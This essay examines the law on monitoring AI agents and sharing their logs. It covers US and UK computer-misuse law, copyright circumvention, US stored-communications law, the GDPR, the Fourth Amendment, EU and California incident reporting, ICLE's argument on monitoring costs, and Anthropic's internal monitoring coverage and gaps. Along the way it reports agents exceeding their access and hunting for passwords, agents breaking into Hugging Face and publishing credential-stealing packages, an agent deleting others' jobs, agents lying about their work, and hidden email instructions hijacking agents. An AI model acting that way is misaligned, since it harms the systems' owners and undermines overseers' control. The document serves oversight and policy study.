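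The unresolved question about control could cause problems for developers that supervise their agents more closely. A developer that can pause or redirect an agent during a run has more control over it than one that only reads the log afterwards. A website's owner could cite that control as evidence that the developer was the one entering the site. The argument would be stronger against a developer that steers the agent than against one that only shuts it down, because stopping an agent is not much like gaining entry.

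### A researcher who breaks the terms of service

Outside researchers usually cannot see a developer's logs, so they run the agent themselves and record what it does. Suppose a researcher in Boston opens a paid account with the developer that supplies the Frankfurt bank. She gives the agent a task it cannot finish with the access it has and checks whether it looks for other people's passwords. The developer's terms forbid attempts to get around its safeguards.

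In the United States, breaking those terms is probably not a crime in itself. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), academics wanted to create fake accounts on job websites to test for discrimination, and a federal judge in Washington held that violating the websites' terms would not breach the CFAA. Van Buren supports that conclusion but did not settle the question. The developer could still close the researcher's account and sue her for breach of contract.

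Her position gets worse if the developer orders her to stop and she opens another account under a different name, because that looks more like what Power Ventures did. It would be even worse if she persuaded the agent to open another customer's files on the developer's servers, because those files are plainly off limits to her. The $5,000 threshold would not protect her for long, since investigating her activity could easily cost that much. In the Amazon case, the trial court counted toward the threshold the hours Amazon's employees had spent detecting and blocking Comet, and the appeals court did not say whether that was right.

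Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function, intending to access a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and does not have consent from someone who is. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

That phrase has made permission narrower than in the United States. In a 1999 extradition case, the House of Lords considered an American Express employee who could open any customer's account on her computer but had permission to open only those assigned to her. It held that her permission did not extend to the others merely because they contained the same kind of data. An American court might also treat those accounts as off limits, but after Van Buren it would have to decide whether a workplace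 instruction is enough to make them so.

If the Boston researcher moved to London, the developer could argue that it had consented to ordinary use of its agent but not to attempts to defeat its safeguards. She has read the terms, so she could hardly deny knowing about that limit. Her lawyers would reply that she used an account she had paid for and accessed no data that was closed to her. The Act provides no defence for good intentions or public benefit, so the outcome would depend on how a court interpreted the developer's consent, or on a prosecutor's decision not to charge her.

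### Breaking a digital lock

A researcher may also want to inspect the harness on her own laptop to find out which actions it leaves out of the log. If the developer has encrypted the program, bypassing the encryption may violate section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. Congress passed it in 1998, when film and music companies feared mass copying. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, even if the researcher used only her own computer.

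Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. An exemption for good-faith security research has existed since 2015. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the computer's owner, and must be testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw.

In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for another exemption, to cover work on the trustworthiness of generative AI. It would have let them bypass technical measures to study bias and other harmful behaviour that is not a security flaw in the usual sense. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported protection for such research. The Copyright Office agreed that the research was important but recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed its advice. The Office found that researchers' difficulties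 came mainly from companies' terms of service and their power to suspend accounts, neither of which an exemption from section 1201 would have changed. The Librarian renewed the existing security exemption until the next round ends in 2027.

The Office was probably right about the cause, because someone who types a cleverly worded prompt into her own account may not be circumventing an access control, and the developer can stop her by closing the account. But the refusal leaves it unclear which research on agents the security exemption covers. If hidden instructions in an email make an agent leak files, they exploit a vulnerability, so research on them should qualify. An agent that does poor work and then lies about it is harder to describe as a security flaw, although a bank that relied on the agent might consider it just as dangerous.

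The exemption also helps less with repeating an experiment than with doing it the first time. It covers the act of circumvention, while section 1201 separately restricts distributing tools made for that purpose. A researcher who wrote a program to unlock the harness could publish her findings, but would take a legal risk by giving the program to colleagues who wanted to check them.

### Protection for good-faith research

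In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be looking for a security flaw or vulnerability, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve the security or safety of that type of device or service. The department also said it would not prosecute people merely for breaking a website's terms of service.

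This policy makes it unlikely that the Boston researcher would face federal charges for using her own account. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop the developer from suing her, and a later administration could withdraw it. Like the copyright exemption, the policy covers only research aimed at finding a security flaw or vulnerability.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers make two voluntary commitments. Under the legal one, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing problems. Under the technical one, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for that work. To keep criminals from claiming this protection, the paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers. It also suggested that people who lost their accounts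 could appeal to an independent reviewer.

The second commitment addresses the obstacle that the Copyright Office identified. The first could do more than prevent a lawsuit, because computer-misuse laws depend on permission. If the developer authorises a kind of test in advance, a researcher who stays within the authorised limits can argue that her access was lawful in both the United States and the United Kingdom. But the developer can give permission only for its own systems, so it cannot authorise her to send the agent into a bank's network. It could also exclude the tests most likely to embarrass it.

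In the UK, only Parliament can add a defence to the Computer Misuse Act. The government began reviewing the Act in 2021. Members of the House of Lords later proposed adding a defence for security researchers to the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but the government opposed this. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they met certain safeguards. He did not publish a draft, and the cybersecurity bill the government had introduced the month before did not include such a defence.

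A legal defence for research into vulnerabilities would help someone who discovered that a hidden line in an email could take over the Frankfurt agent. It might not help a researcher testing whether the agent would search for passwords when nobody was attacking it, unless Parliament defined "vulnerability" broadly enough to include the agent's own behaviour.

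## Passing logs to evaluators and governments

A company that lawfully holds an agent log may still break the law by giving it to someone else. Suppose the developer behind the Frankfurt agent notices failed logins like the engineer's at several other customers. It may want an evaluator, an independent organisation that tests AI models, to study the logs, and it may want to warn a government. US law on stored messages and the GDPR restrict both. If a government orders the developer to search its users' logs, the US Constitution becomes an obstacle too.

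### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law, forbids companies that serve the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of messages they hold to "any person or entity" (text from FindLaw). The ban therefore covers disclosure to evaluators as well as to the police.

The Act lets a company give other records about a customer, such as the times of an agent's runs, to anyone except a government. A government needs an exception or a legal order to get them. The developer could therefore send an evaluator the times and outcomes of 10,000 runs, but not the text of any prompts.

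Several exceptions allow a company to disclose contents. The simplest is consent from the sender, an intended recipient or, for a storage or processing service, the subscriber. The bank could agree in its contract that the developer may send flagged runs to a named evaluator. A company may also disclose contents when necessary to provide its service or protect its own rights or property. This exception would probably cover sending a log to a security firm after an attack on the developer's servers, but it fits research into a model's behaviour less well.

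In an emergency, a company may disclose contents to a government if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires it to act without delay. This exception fits the case of a user who seems about to release a pathogen, but not that of a user who has spent months learning how to make one, or of an agent that enters the wrong system at a bank. Another exception lets a company give the police contents that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appear to concern a crime. A developer whose monitor looks for crimes would have trouble arguing that it obtained such contents inadvertently. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also permits some sharing of data about cyber threats.

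### Whether an AI developer is a covered provider

The Act covers companies that let users send and receive electronic communications and companies that offer the public remote storage or processing. AI developers do not obviously fall into either group, because a person who types a prompt is writing to a machine.

Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that developers belong to at least one of the two groups. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications, although only a computer answers. They have also counted search queries, which closely resemble prompts, as contents. Federal investigators seem to agree. In 2025 a Homeland Security agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to get a ChatGPT user's data from OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn admits that the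 agent may have reused his standard wording. OpenAI says it gives user content to the police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Act probably prevents parties to civil lawsuits from using subpoenas to get chats from developers.

The argument that the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover AI developers' logs relies on section 2702, which protects what a storage or processing company holds only if the company has no authority to access the contents for purposes other than storage or processing. Many developers' terms let them read prompts to improve their models or look for misuse. In Snap v. Superior Court (2024), a California appeals court used similar reasoning to hold that the companies behind Snapchat and Instagram fell outside the Act, and the state's supreme court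 agreed to review the decision. If courts applied that reasoning to AI, a developer's right to monitor its users would remove their protection under the Act, and the developer could share their logs more freely. But a cautious developer will assume that the Act covers it, since users can sue over unlawful disclosures.

The Act's ban does not apply to the Frankfurt bank because the bank provides the agent only to its staff, not to the public. For the same reason, the ban should not apply to a developer's logs of agents that only its employees use.

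### A European log for an American evaluator

The GDPR adds two sets of conditions for sending the Frankfurt log to an evaluator in the United States. The first concerns the developer's role. If the developer sends the log to find out why its model attempts logins that nobody asked for, it acts as a controller rather than as the bank's processor, and it will probably breach its contract unless the bank has agreed. The developer could instead hire the evaluator as a subcontractor, with the bank's authorisation, but the evaluator could then use the log only for the bank's purposes, not for its own research.

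The second set of rules allows personal data to leave the EU only if it remains adequately protected. The European Commission considers protection adequate at American organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a certification scheme from 2023. But only organisations that the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation can supervise may join, which rules out most non-profit evaluators. Such an evaluator would normally have to sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses, and the sender would have to assess whether American law allows the evaluator to comply with them.

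These conditions apply even though the developer already holds the log in the United States, because the data must stay protected each time someone passes it on. The bank could not avoid them by keeping the log on a server in Frankfurt and letting the evaluator read it from California, since European regulators treat remote access from abroad as a transfer.

European courts have worried most about American intelligence agencies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets those agencies make communications companies hand over foreigners' messages, and in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the previous transfer framework partly because of it. Pervaiz (2026) points out that the Stored Communications Act's definitions of a provider also shape who counts as a provider under Section 702. A developer that calls itself a communications provider to protect its users from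 the American police therefore strengthens the argument that Section 702 applies to it.

The developer could send a pseudonymised extract of the logs, which might not count as personal data when the evaluator holds it. The developer could also recreate the failed login with invented customers and let the evaluator test the model on it. That would show whether the model stays within its access limits in the test, but not how often it exceeds them in real use.

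### When a company's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not restrict a company that searches on its own initiative and then calls the police. In United States v. Jacobsen (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and alerted federal agents. The Supreme Court held that an agent who looked inside again had not conducted a new search, because he could learn little that the employees had not already told him.

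The Fourth Amendment applies to a company that acts as the government's agent. In *United States of America v. Guy Rosenschein* (2025), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the police or serve its own ends. Chatstep, a chatroom service, had scanned users' images with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse images. Chatstep was worried about its reputation and advertising, had found PhotoDNA through a web search, and had applied twice before it got permission to use it. The court held that neither Chatstep nor Microsoft was a government agent. An AI developer that scans for misuse to protect its own business is in much the same position.

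A law that ordered developers to scan every prompt would change that, because it would almost certainly make them government agents. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), federal rules required railways to test some employees for drugs and allowed them to test others. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to both kinds of test. The Court included the optional tests because the government had removed the legal barriers to them and made clear that it wanted to share the results. A law that lifted privacy rules so that developers could scan prompts, and gave officials access to the results, might therefore make developers government agents too.

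Even a government agent conducts a search only by intruding on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Since the 1970s, the Supreme Court has held that people generally lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to a company, such as their bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal ruling on whether this "third-party doctrine" covers chatbot histories. National Law Review reports that the judge who upheld the order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations said users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, but he was deciding an evidence dispute between private companies.

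The third-party doctrine now looks weaker. In June, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police conducted a search when they obtained from Google the locations of phones near a robbed credit union, even though users had switched on the tracking feature themselves. The Court compared the location records to emails and documents, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A conversation with an AI model is more like an email or a document than a bank statement. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the ruling "casts serious doubt" on the doctrine for digital information.

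If scanning users' prompts is a government search, it normally requires a warrant, which a judge may issue only on probable cause and for a specified target. No judge could issue one for everybody who uses an AI model, so the government would need an exception. One possible exception comes from Skinner, in which the Court upheld warrantless drug tests of railway employees because the tests served railway safety rather than ordinary policing, and because the employees had chosen to work in a heavily regulated industry. A government could argue that scanning for biological weapons also serves public safety. That argument would be weaker if the results went straight to prosecutors, and the general public, unlike railway employees, has not accepted close supervision.

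### Child abuse reports and the Ackerman case

Congress avoided this problem when it wrote the law on child sexual abuse material. Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), requires online companies to report apparent cases they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Under the law, companies have no duty to monitor users or search for such material, and they decide what to include in each report. The penalties for knowingly failing to report have since risen, and the largest companies face fines of up to $850,000 for a first failure, according to the U.S. Code as of January 2026.

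Developers already file these reports. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 of them in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic 2026). Of these, 12,614 came from matching the fingerprints of known images and 2,018 from a classifier for detecting new ones.

Even when a company's search is lawful, the Fourth Amendment can limit what officials do with the result. In 2013 an AOL filter matched one of four images attached to an email from Walter Ackerman. AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four images without a warrant. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States of America v. Walter E. Ackerman* (2016), Judge Neil Gorsuch held that NCMEC was part of the government or at least its agent, because Congress had given it special law enforcement powers and up to 75% of its budget came from federal funds. The analyst had also examined more than AOL's filter had, so the Fourth Amendment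 applied. Ackerman still did not go free, because in *United States of America v. Walter Ackerman* (2020) the Tenth Circuit allowed the evidence on the ground that NCMEC had relied in good faith on the reporting law.

An agent log could easily cause the same difficulty. If a developer's classifier flags one request and the developer sends the complete log to an agency, an official who reads the rest may be conducting a search. The government would also find it harder to argue that the official learned nothing new, because a classifier only estimates that something is wrong, while a fingerprint match identifies a known image almost with certainty. The developer could reduce the risk by having an employee read the relevant part first and sending only that, leaving the agency to get a warrant for the rest. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer would have to do that first reading,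 because OpenAI receives only an alert's category and severity.

### Reporting, record-keeping and catastrophic misuse

*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, applies these precedents to catastrophic misuse of AI, such as designing a deadly virus or attacking critical infrastructure. US developers now monitor their users largely by choice. This arrangement is weak because a user banned by one developer can move to another that knows nothing about the ban.

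One remedy is to require companies to report what they find without requiring them to search, as the child abuse law does. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Such a law should survive a Fourth Amendment challenge because, as a federal appeals court put it, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". But a company that must report whatever it finds may prefer not to look. De Mello Barreto warns that developers could adopt encryption that prevents even them from reading prompts, or move their models onto users' own devices.

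Google's response to police demands suggests this concern is realistic. It received 982 warrants to identify phones near a crime scene in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved users' location records from its servers to their devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

The other remedy is to require developers to keep records, as banks must. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks record their customers' identities and transactions, and report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. De Mello Barreto attributes the ruling to three features: the government needed legal process to get the records, the Act covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records clearly served law enforcement. An AI law could make developers record a few high-risk patterns of use and require officials to get a warrant to see the records.

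One objection is that conversations with an AI model reveal far more than payments do. When the Supreme Court protected phone location data in 2018, it considered how revealing and extensive the data was and whether companies collected it automatically. De Mello Barreto thought automatic collection was AI users' weakest argument, because they choose what to type. That choice probably matters less since Chatrie.

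The bank analogy is also flawed because a bank already knows the amount of every payment it processes, so it can apply a threshold without inspecting anything extra. A developer can recognise an attempt to build a weapon only by analysing what people write, so a duty to record dangerous patterns is very close to a duty to search for them. The child abuse law avoids imposing a duty to search.

De Mello Barreto suggests safeguards that would make such a law easier to defend. Automated systems would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic risk. Developers would not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, and would delete records after a set period unless a warrant required otherwise. The police could not use the records to pursue lesser crimes, an independent board would review the monitoring, and people could sue over improper access.

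I think a law with these limits would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, but a general order to scan for crime would have very little. Courts usually remedy an unlawful search by excluding the evidence from a criminal trial, which would not undo a developer's decision to block a dangerous user. But a court could also suspend the law, which would make the developer's monitoring voluntary again.

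### Monitoring a developer's own models

A law could instead require developers to monitor the agents they use internally, including models they have not released. This raises a much smaller constitutional problem, because the logs mostly record software and employees working on company systems, and the employees have usually been told that the company monitors them. These employees are more like the railway employees in Skinner than like members of the public who confide in a chatbot.

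However, the developer has its own Fourth Amendment rights. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they had to comply. A law that gave inspectors access to a developer's internal logs would need to provide the same chance.

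Internal logs can also contain outsiders' data. OpenAI has admitted that its agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, according to an article the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published alongside its piece *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A monitoring law could require developers to remove such material before they pass a log on, unless the material is itself the evidence.

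### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires and any additional information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, through a programming interface or the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse, and the maximum fine is 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

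"Additional information" could include agent logs, although the AI Act does not mention them here. The GDPR would allow a developer to hand over personal data that a valid request requires, but the Stored Communications Act might not. Its emergency exception applies only to American authorities, and its exception for foreign governments depends on agreements for criminal investigations. An American developer covered by the Stored Communications Act would probably need consent before giving users' conversations to the AI Office, but it could supply logs of its own tests much more easily.

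### Whether incident reports need user content

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. According to LawAI, the Act's definition covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It may therefore not cover a hack that causes no physical damage. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. It is also uncertain how far the Act applies to models that companies use only internally.

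OpenAI's conduct reflects this uncertainty. In July 2026, about 700 of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

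An incident report to the AI Office may have to describe user content but rarely needs to reproduce it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, calls for an analysis of an incident's causes, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. If a user's prompt set off the incident, the developer would have to explain what the user requested, but could usually do so without naming the user or attaching the whole log.

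California requires less. Under SB 53, its law on the most capable models, a developer must report the date of a "critical safety incident", the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. None of this requires user content. But according to LawAI, three of the law's four kinds of incident count only if they have already caused physical harm, which would exclude many break-ins by agents. The state may pass reports to the federal government but not to other developers whose models might have the same fault. The AI Act allows somewhat more sharing, since Article 78(5) lets EU regulators give confidential information to foreign counterparts that have agreed to protect it.

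LawAI wants California to be able to compel records and testimony after an incident, and to require developers to preserve the evidence for five years. Investigators could then read the log that a report was based on. If the log contained European users' data, the GDPR would still require the developer to justify keeping it for five years.

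## How much monitoring is lost, and whether law is the cause

Investigators can only read logs that a developer has made. In its March 2026 response to NIST, ICLE argued that companies make too few logs because the law is unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the most capable models, have published details of how they monitor their own agents. The reasons they give for gaps in this monitoring provide a partial check on ICLE's argument.

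### ICLE's "Telemetry Paradox"

ICLE accepts that privacy and communications laws rarely prohibit monitoring outright. Its complaint is that a company cannot tell beforehand how a court or regulator will classify a particular log. The argument runs:

1. A company needs detailed records to keep an agent secure, and those records are also regulated data about people.
2. The legal categories fit agents badly, so the company cannot know in advance which records are lawful.
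3. This uncertainty makes monitoring more expensive, because the company pays for legal review and deletion tools and sets money aside for lawsuits. It also makes monitoring less useful, because the company may hesitate to rely on a doubtful log after an incident.
4. Companies therefore monitor too little, and small ones cut back the most.

ICLE calls this the "Telemetry Paradox" (telemetry is the data a system reports about its own operation). In one of its examples, a hospital uses an agent to process insurance claims. The hospital needs records of the agent's tool calls and reasoning to notice billing anomalies or hidden instructions, but those records can contain patients' health information.

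ICLE also argues that the danger compounds when several laws apply to one log, because the chance of breaking at least one "rises faster than the sum of individual risks". This is mathematically wrong, because that chance can never exceed the sum. If each of five laws carries a 5% risk, the chance of breaking at least one is at most 25%, and about 23% if the risks are independent. The argument would be stronger if ICLE meant that laws can conflict, so that a company breaks one by obeying another.

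### Which premises rest on evidence

For the most part, these laws do not ban monitoring. The GDPR permits much of it on conditions, and German works councils can usually only delay or shape it. California's all-party consent rule and the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data come closer to bans.

Direct evidence also supports the claim that the law is uncertain. Judges in California use two different tests to decide whether a software vendor is an eavesdropper, and it is unclear whether a safety recorder on a laptop counts as "strictly necessary" under the ePrivacy Directive.

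ICLE bases its claim that uncertainty reduces monitoring largely on research into other kinds of investment. It cites a study by the economists Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen, in which companies' first-year investment responded about half as much to changes in demand when uncertainty was high as when it was low. It also cites Fabrizio's finding that companies invest less when they expect regulation to change, even if current policy favours them.

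These findings, though real, may not apply well to logging. Waiting is valuable when a decision is hard to reverse, such as building a power station, but a company can switch logging off again and delete the logs. ICLE replies that a logging system needs a large investment at the start. That may be true of storing and analysing logs at a big company, but an agent's harness already handles every action, so recording them is comparatively cheap. The research ICLE cites that is closest to logging is an analysis by Kianpour and Raza, which found that volatile regulation leads companies to "wait and see" before they invest in cybersecurity.

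The evidence on small companies is less direct, because it concerns apps and web technology rather than AI. One study found that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps on Google Play out of the market, and others found that it increased concentration among suppliers of web technology. This suggests that privacy law can hurt small firms, but some of the apps that left may have depended on collecting data that the law meant to restrict. ICLE itself says only that "analogous pressures likely affect AI deployments".

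ICLE does not identify a company that went without agent logs because of legal doubt, or estimate how many have. It cites an analysis of 27 major enforcement cases in Singapore between 2022 and 2024, which found that logging and monitoring were among the security controls organisations most often failed to carry out. ICLE concludes that organisations struggle with monitoring even after they formally adopt a security standard. This suggests that lack of skill or effort can leave the same gaps as legal uncertainty.

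### The Gordon–Loeb model

To explain how legal risk reduces monitoring, ICLE uses a model of security spending that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. A firm faces a chance v of a breach if it spends nothing, and a breach would cost it L. If it spends z on security, the chance falls to S(z,v). The firm chooses z to maximise the loss it expects to avoid, minus what it spends:

[v − S(z,v)]L − z

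It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

In an illustrative case, with money in millions of dollars, let v = 0.5, L = 10 and S = v/(z + 1). The firm then maximises 5 − 5/(z + 1) − z. The best z satisfies 5/(z + 1)² = 1, which gives:

z = √5 − 1 ≈ 1.24

The firm spends about $1.24 million, and the chance of a breach falls from 50% to about 22%.

Now suppose that legal risk raises the cost of monitoring by half, so that what used to cost $1 costs $1.50. If z still measures monitoring at its old price, the best choice satisfies 5/(z + 1)² = 1.5, which gives:

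z = √(5/1.5) − 1 ≈ 0.83

The firm buys a third less monitoring, and the chance of a breach rises to about 27%. It still spends about $1.24 million in total (0.83 × 1.5 ≈ 1.24), so somebody who looked only at its security budget would not notice the cut.

The same increase is worse for a firm with less to lose. If L is 3 instead of 10, the best z is √1.5 − 1, or about 0.22, before the increase and exactly zero after it. In this example, the model supports ICLE's claim that legal risk does the most damage to monitoring at small companies.

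Unlike a higher cost per unit, a fixed legal cost, such as the fee for one legal opinion, does not change the best z unless it exceeds the total net benefit of monitoring. Above that limit, the firm stops monitoring entirely. The limit is about $1.5 million for the larger firm and about $50,000 for the smaller one.

### What the model cannot show

The model shows that a higher cost reduces monitoring, but it does not estimate how much legal risk raises the cost. The increase of one half and the formula for S are both assumptions. The model also treats the cost as known, although ICLE's argument is about companies that do not know what the law will cost them.

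Law can also increase the benefit of monitoring. ICLE notes that European regulators' guidance on data breaches describes cases in which stolen data left no trace in the logs, a gap that regulators may later criticise. Suppose that poor monitoring exposed the larger firm to another $5 million in fines and claims after a breach. L would rise to 15, and the best z would be √(7.5/1.5) − 1, which is 1.24 again, so the two effects would cancel out. Whether the law as a whole reduces monitoring is therefore an empirical question.

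The basic model also counts only the firm's own losses. It leaves out the harm to a customer when an agent misuses her records, which would justify more monitoring, and the harm to her privacy when strangers read them, which would justify less. ICLE cites a later version that includes losses to outsiders, in which the best spending level rarely exceeds 37% of the expected loss. ICLE concludes that even modest legal ambiguity can remove a substantial share of worthwhile monitoring. But the 37% is a ceiling on spending and does not measure how sharply spending falls when costs rise.

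### Privacy law as an excuse

A more cynical explanation is that companies blame privacy law when they don't want to pay for monitoring. A legal reason sounds more responsible than a tight budget, and outsiders rarely see the legal advice behind it. The company that believed the GDPR stopped it from monitoring its developers' coding consoles may have misunderstood the law, or it may have accepted that reading because it gave the company a reason not to monitor.

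A company's motive is hard to prove, but its behaviour can provide clues. A company that keeps customers' conversations to improve its products, yet says privacy law prevents it from keeping them for security, is probably making an excuse. It is also suspicious if a company closes a gap in monitoring soon after an embarrassing incident, even though the law has not changed.

Both explanations may be true of the same company. An engineer who wants to avoid the work can cite a lawyer's honest doubts, and the lawyer has little reason to resolve them if nobody is asking for the log. Clearer rules would help in either case by reducing the real legal risk and making the excuse less believable.

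### Monitoring that the law is supposed to prevent

Some lost monitoring is simply the law working as intended. ICLE concedes this and offers a test. It considers a restriction avoidable friction if:

- the records mainly help to detect or trace breaches, and do not profile people's behaviour;
- they are less intrusive than a recording of content, with limits on who sees them, how long they last and what else they may be used for; and
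- they reveal little about anyone, as with tool-call metadata or error codes.

A restriction may protect people if it blocks records that reveal much more than security requires, or if it stops an employer from using security data to judge staff performance.

By this test, a rule that stopped the Frankfurt bank from keeping an outline of its agent's tool calls would be friction, while a rule that stopped the engineer's manager from seeing the log would be protection. The test is less useful for the full text of a run, which the bank also needs but which reveals far more. ICLE's case is therefore stronger for metadata, which companies can already justify fairly easily under the GDPR, than for content, where the older laws obstruct monitoring most.

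Monitoring can also create risks. ICLE cites research by Debenedetti and colleagues, who found that attackers could extract private information significantly more effectively by exploiting the filters and monitors around a model than by attacking the model alone. The logs a company keeps can also leak. Any estimate of the harm from lost monitoring should subtract the harm from leaks and misuse that the monitoring would have made possible, and nobody appears to have made such an estimate for AI agents.

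### What Anthropic monitors inside the company

Developers' internal use of AI matters because they may never release their most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model at the time. Customers cannot report problems with a model they never use, so its overseers depend on the company's own logs.

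According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in February a second AI model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that the Claude Code agent made for more than 90% of employees. Each check also covered the earlier steps of the run, so coverage was higher. If the sampling was random, a run with ten such actions had at least a 65% chance of being checked at least once. The monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. After automated filtering, a researcher read summaries of the remaining flags and about 20 full transcripts.

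By April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reported a larger system. It covered most employees, at different rates for different kinds of use:

| Internal use | Share checked |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answers in the most common agent programs | All |
| Other reasoning and answers with signs of tool use | 5% |
| Steps with a consequential tool call in the most common agent programs, including the prompts | 25% |
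| Other traffic through the programming interface with signs of tool use, including the prompts | 0.2% |
| All traffic, as an extra sample | 0.02% |

At a rate of 25%, a run with ten consequential tool calls had about a 94% chance of at least one check that included the prompts. People read about 50 runs a week.

This system did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Training had separate monitors. Anthropic logged every reinforcement learning run and most evaluation runs, so it could investigate them later.

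The August edition of the Risk Report gives similar rates. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes that edition's admission that monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of the computing clusters with the most sensitive resources. The monitoring also left out some non-coding work, although Anthropic logged most of it.

In one incident, an employee whose use of AI was outside the monitoring system gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster, and the agent deleted many other jobs. Staff found out because of the damage. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but had no monitoring record to confirm this.

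On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". It had also built classifiers that can stop a run if a model tries to break out of a test environment, and had begun using similar ones in higher-risk training environments.

### Whether Anthropic blames the law

Anthropic mentions privacy once in its account of the internal gaps, in a footnote to the February report. It says a fairly small minority of employees had opted out of monitoring, and that some of them used Claude Code with user data that needed privacy protections "which our monitor is not yet able to provide".

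The footnote does not specify whether a statute, a contract or the company's own policy required those protections. The words "not yet" suggest that Anthropic saw the gap as an engineering problem it could solve by building a monitor with better protections. Even so, this is a documented case in which concern for other people's data reduced the monitoring of a frontier developer's agents where employees were working with user data.

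The February report also says that Anthropic did not monitor use of Claude Gov, its version of Claude for US national security work. All users need a security clearance and work on an accredited network. Government secrecy rules probably explain this gap, though it concerns a customer's use rather than Anthropic's own.

The other reasons have little to do with law. In its August announcement, Anthropic admitted that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In training, its teams produced new environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to judge each one the software flagged. The company also found misconfigurations and "messy code accumulating over time".

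Mislabelling caused another gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to thezvi, the traffic was labelled for internal use. These filters look for misuse by people and are separate from agent monitoring, but the episode shows that a large gap can last almost a year without any legal obstacle.

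The timing of the August changes is stronger evidence than Anthropic's explanations. The company disclosed the break-ins by its models on 30 July and had expanded its internal monitoring by the end of August. No change in privacy, wiretap or employment law explains the expansion, so the main obstacle to monitoring the agents it added that month must have been something the company could remove itself.

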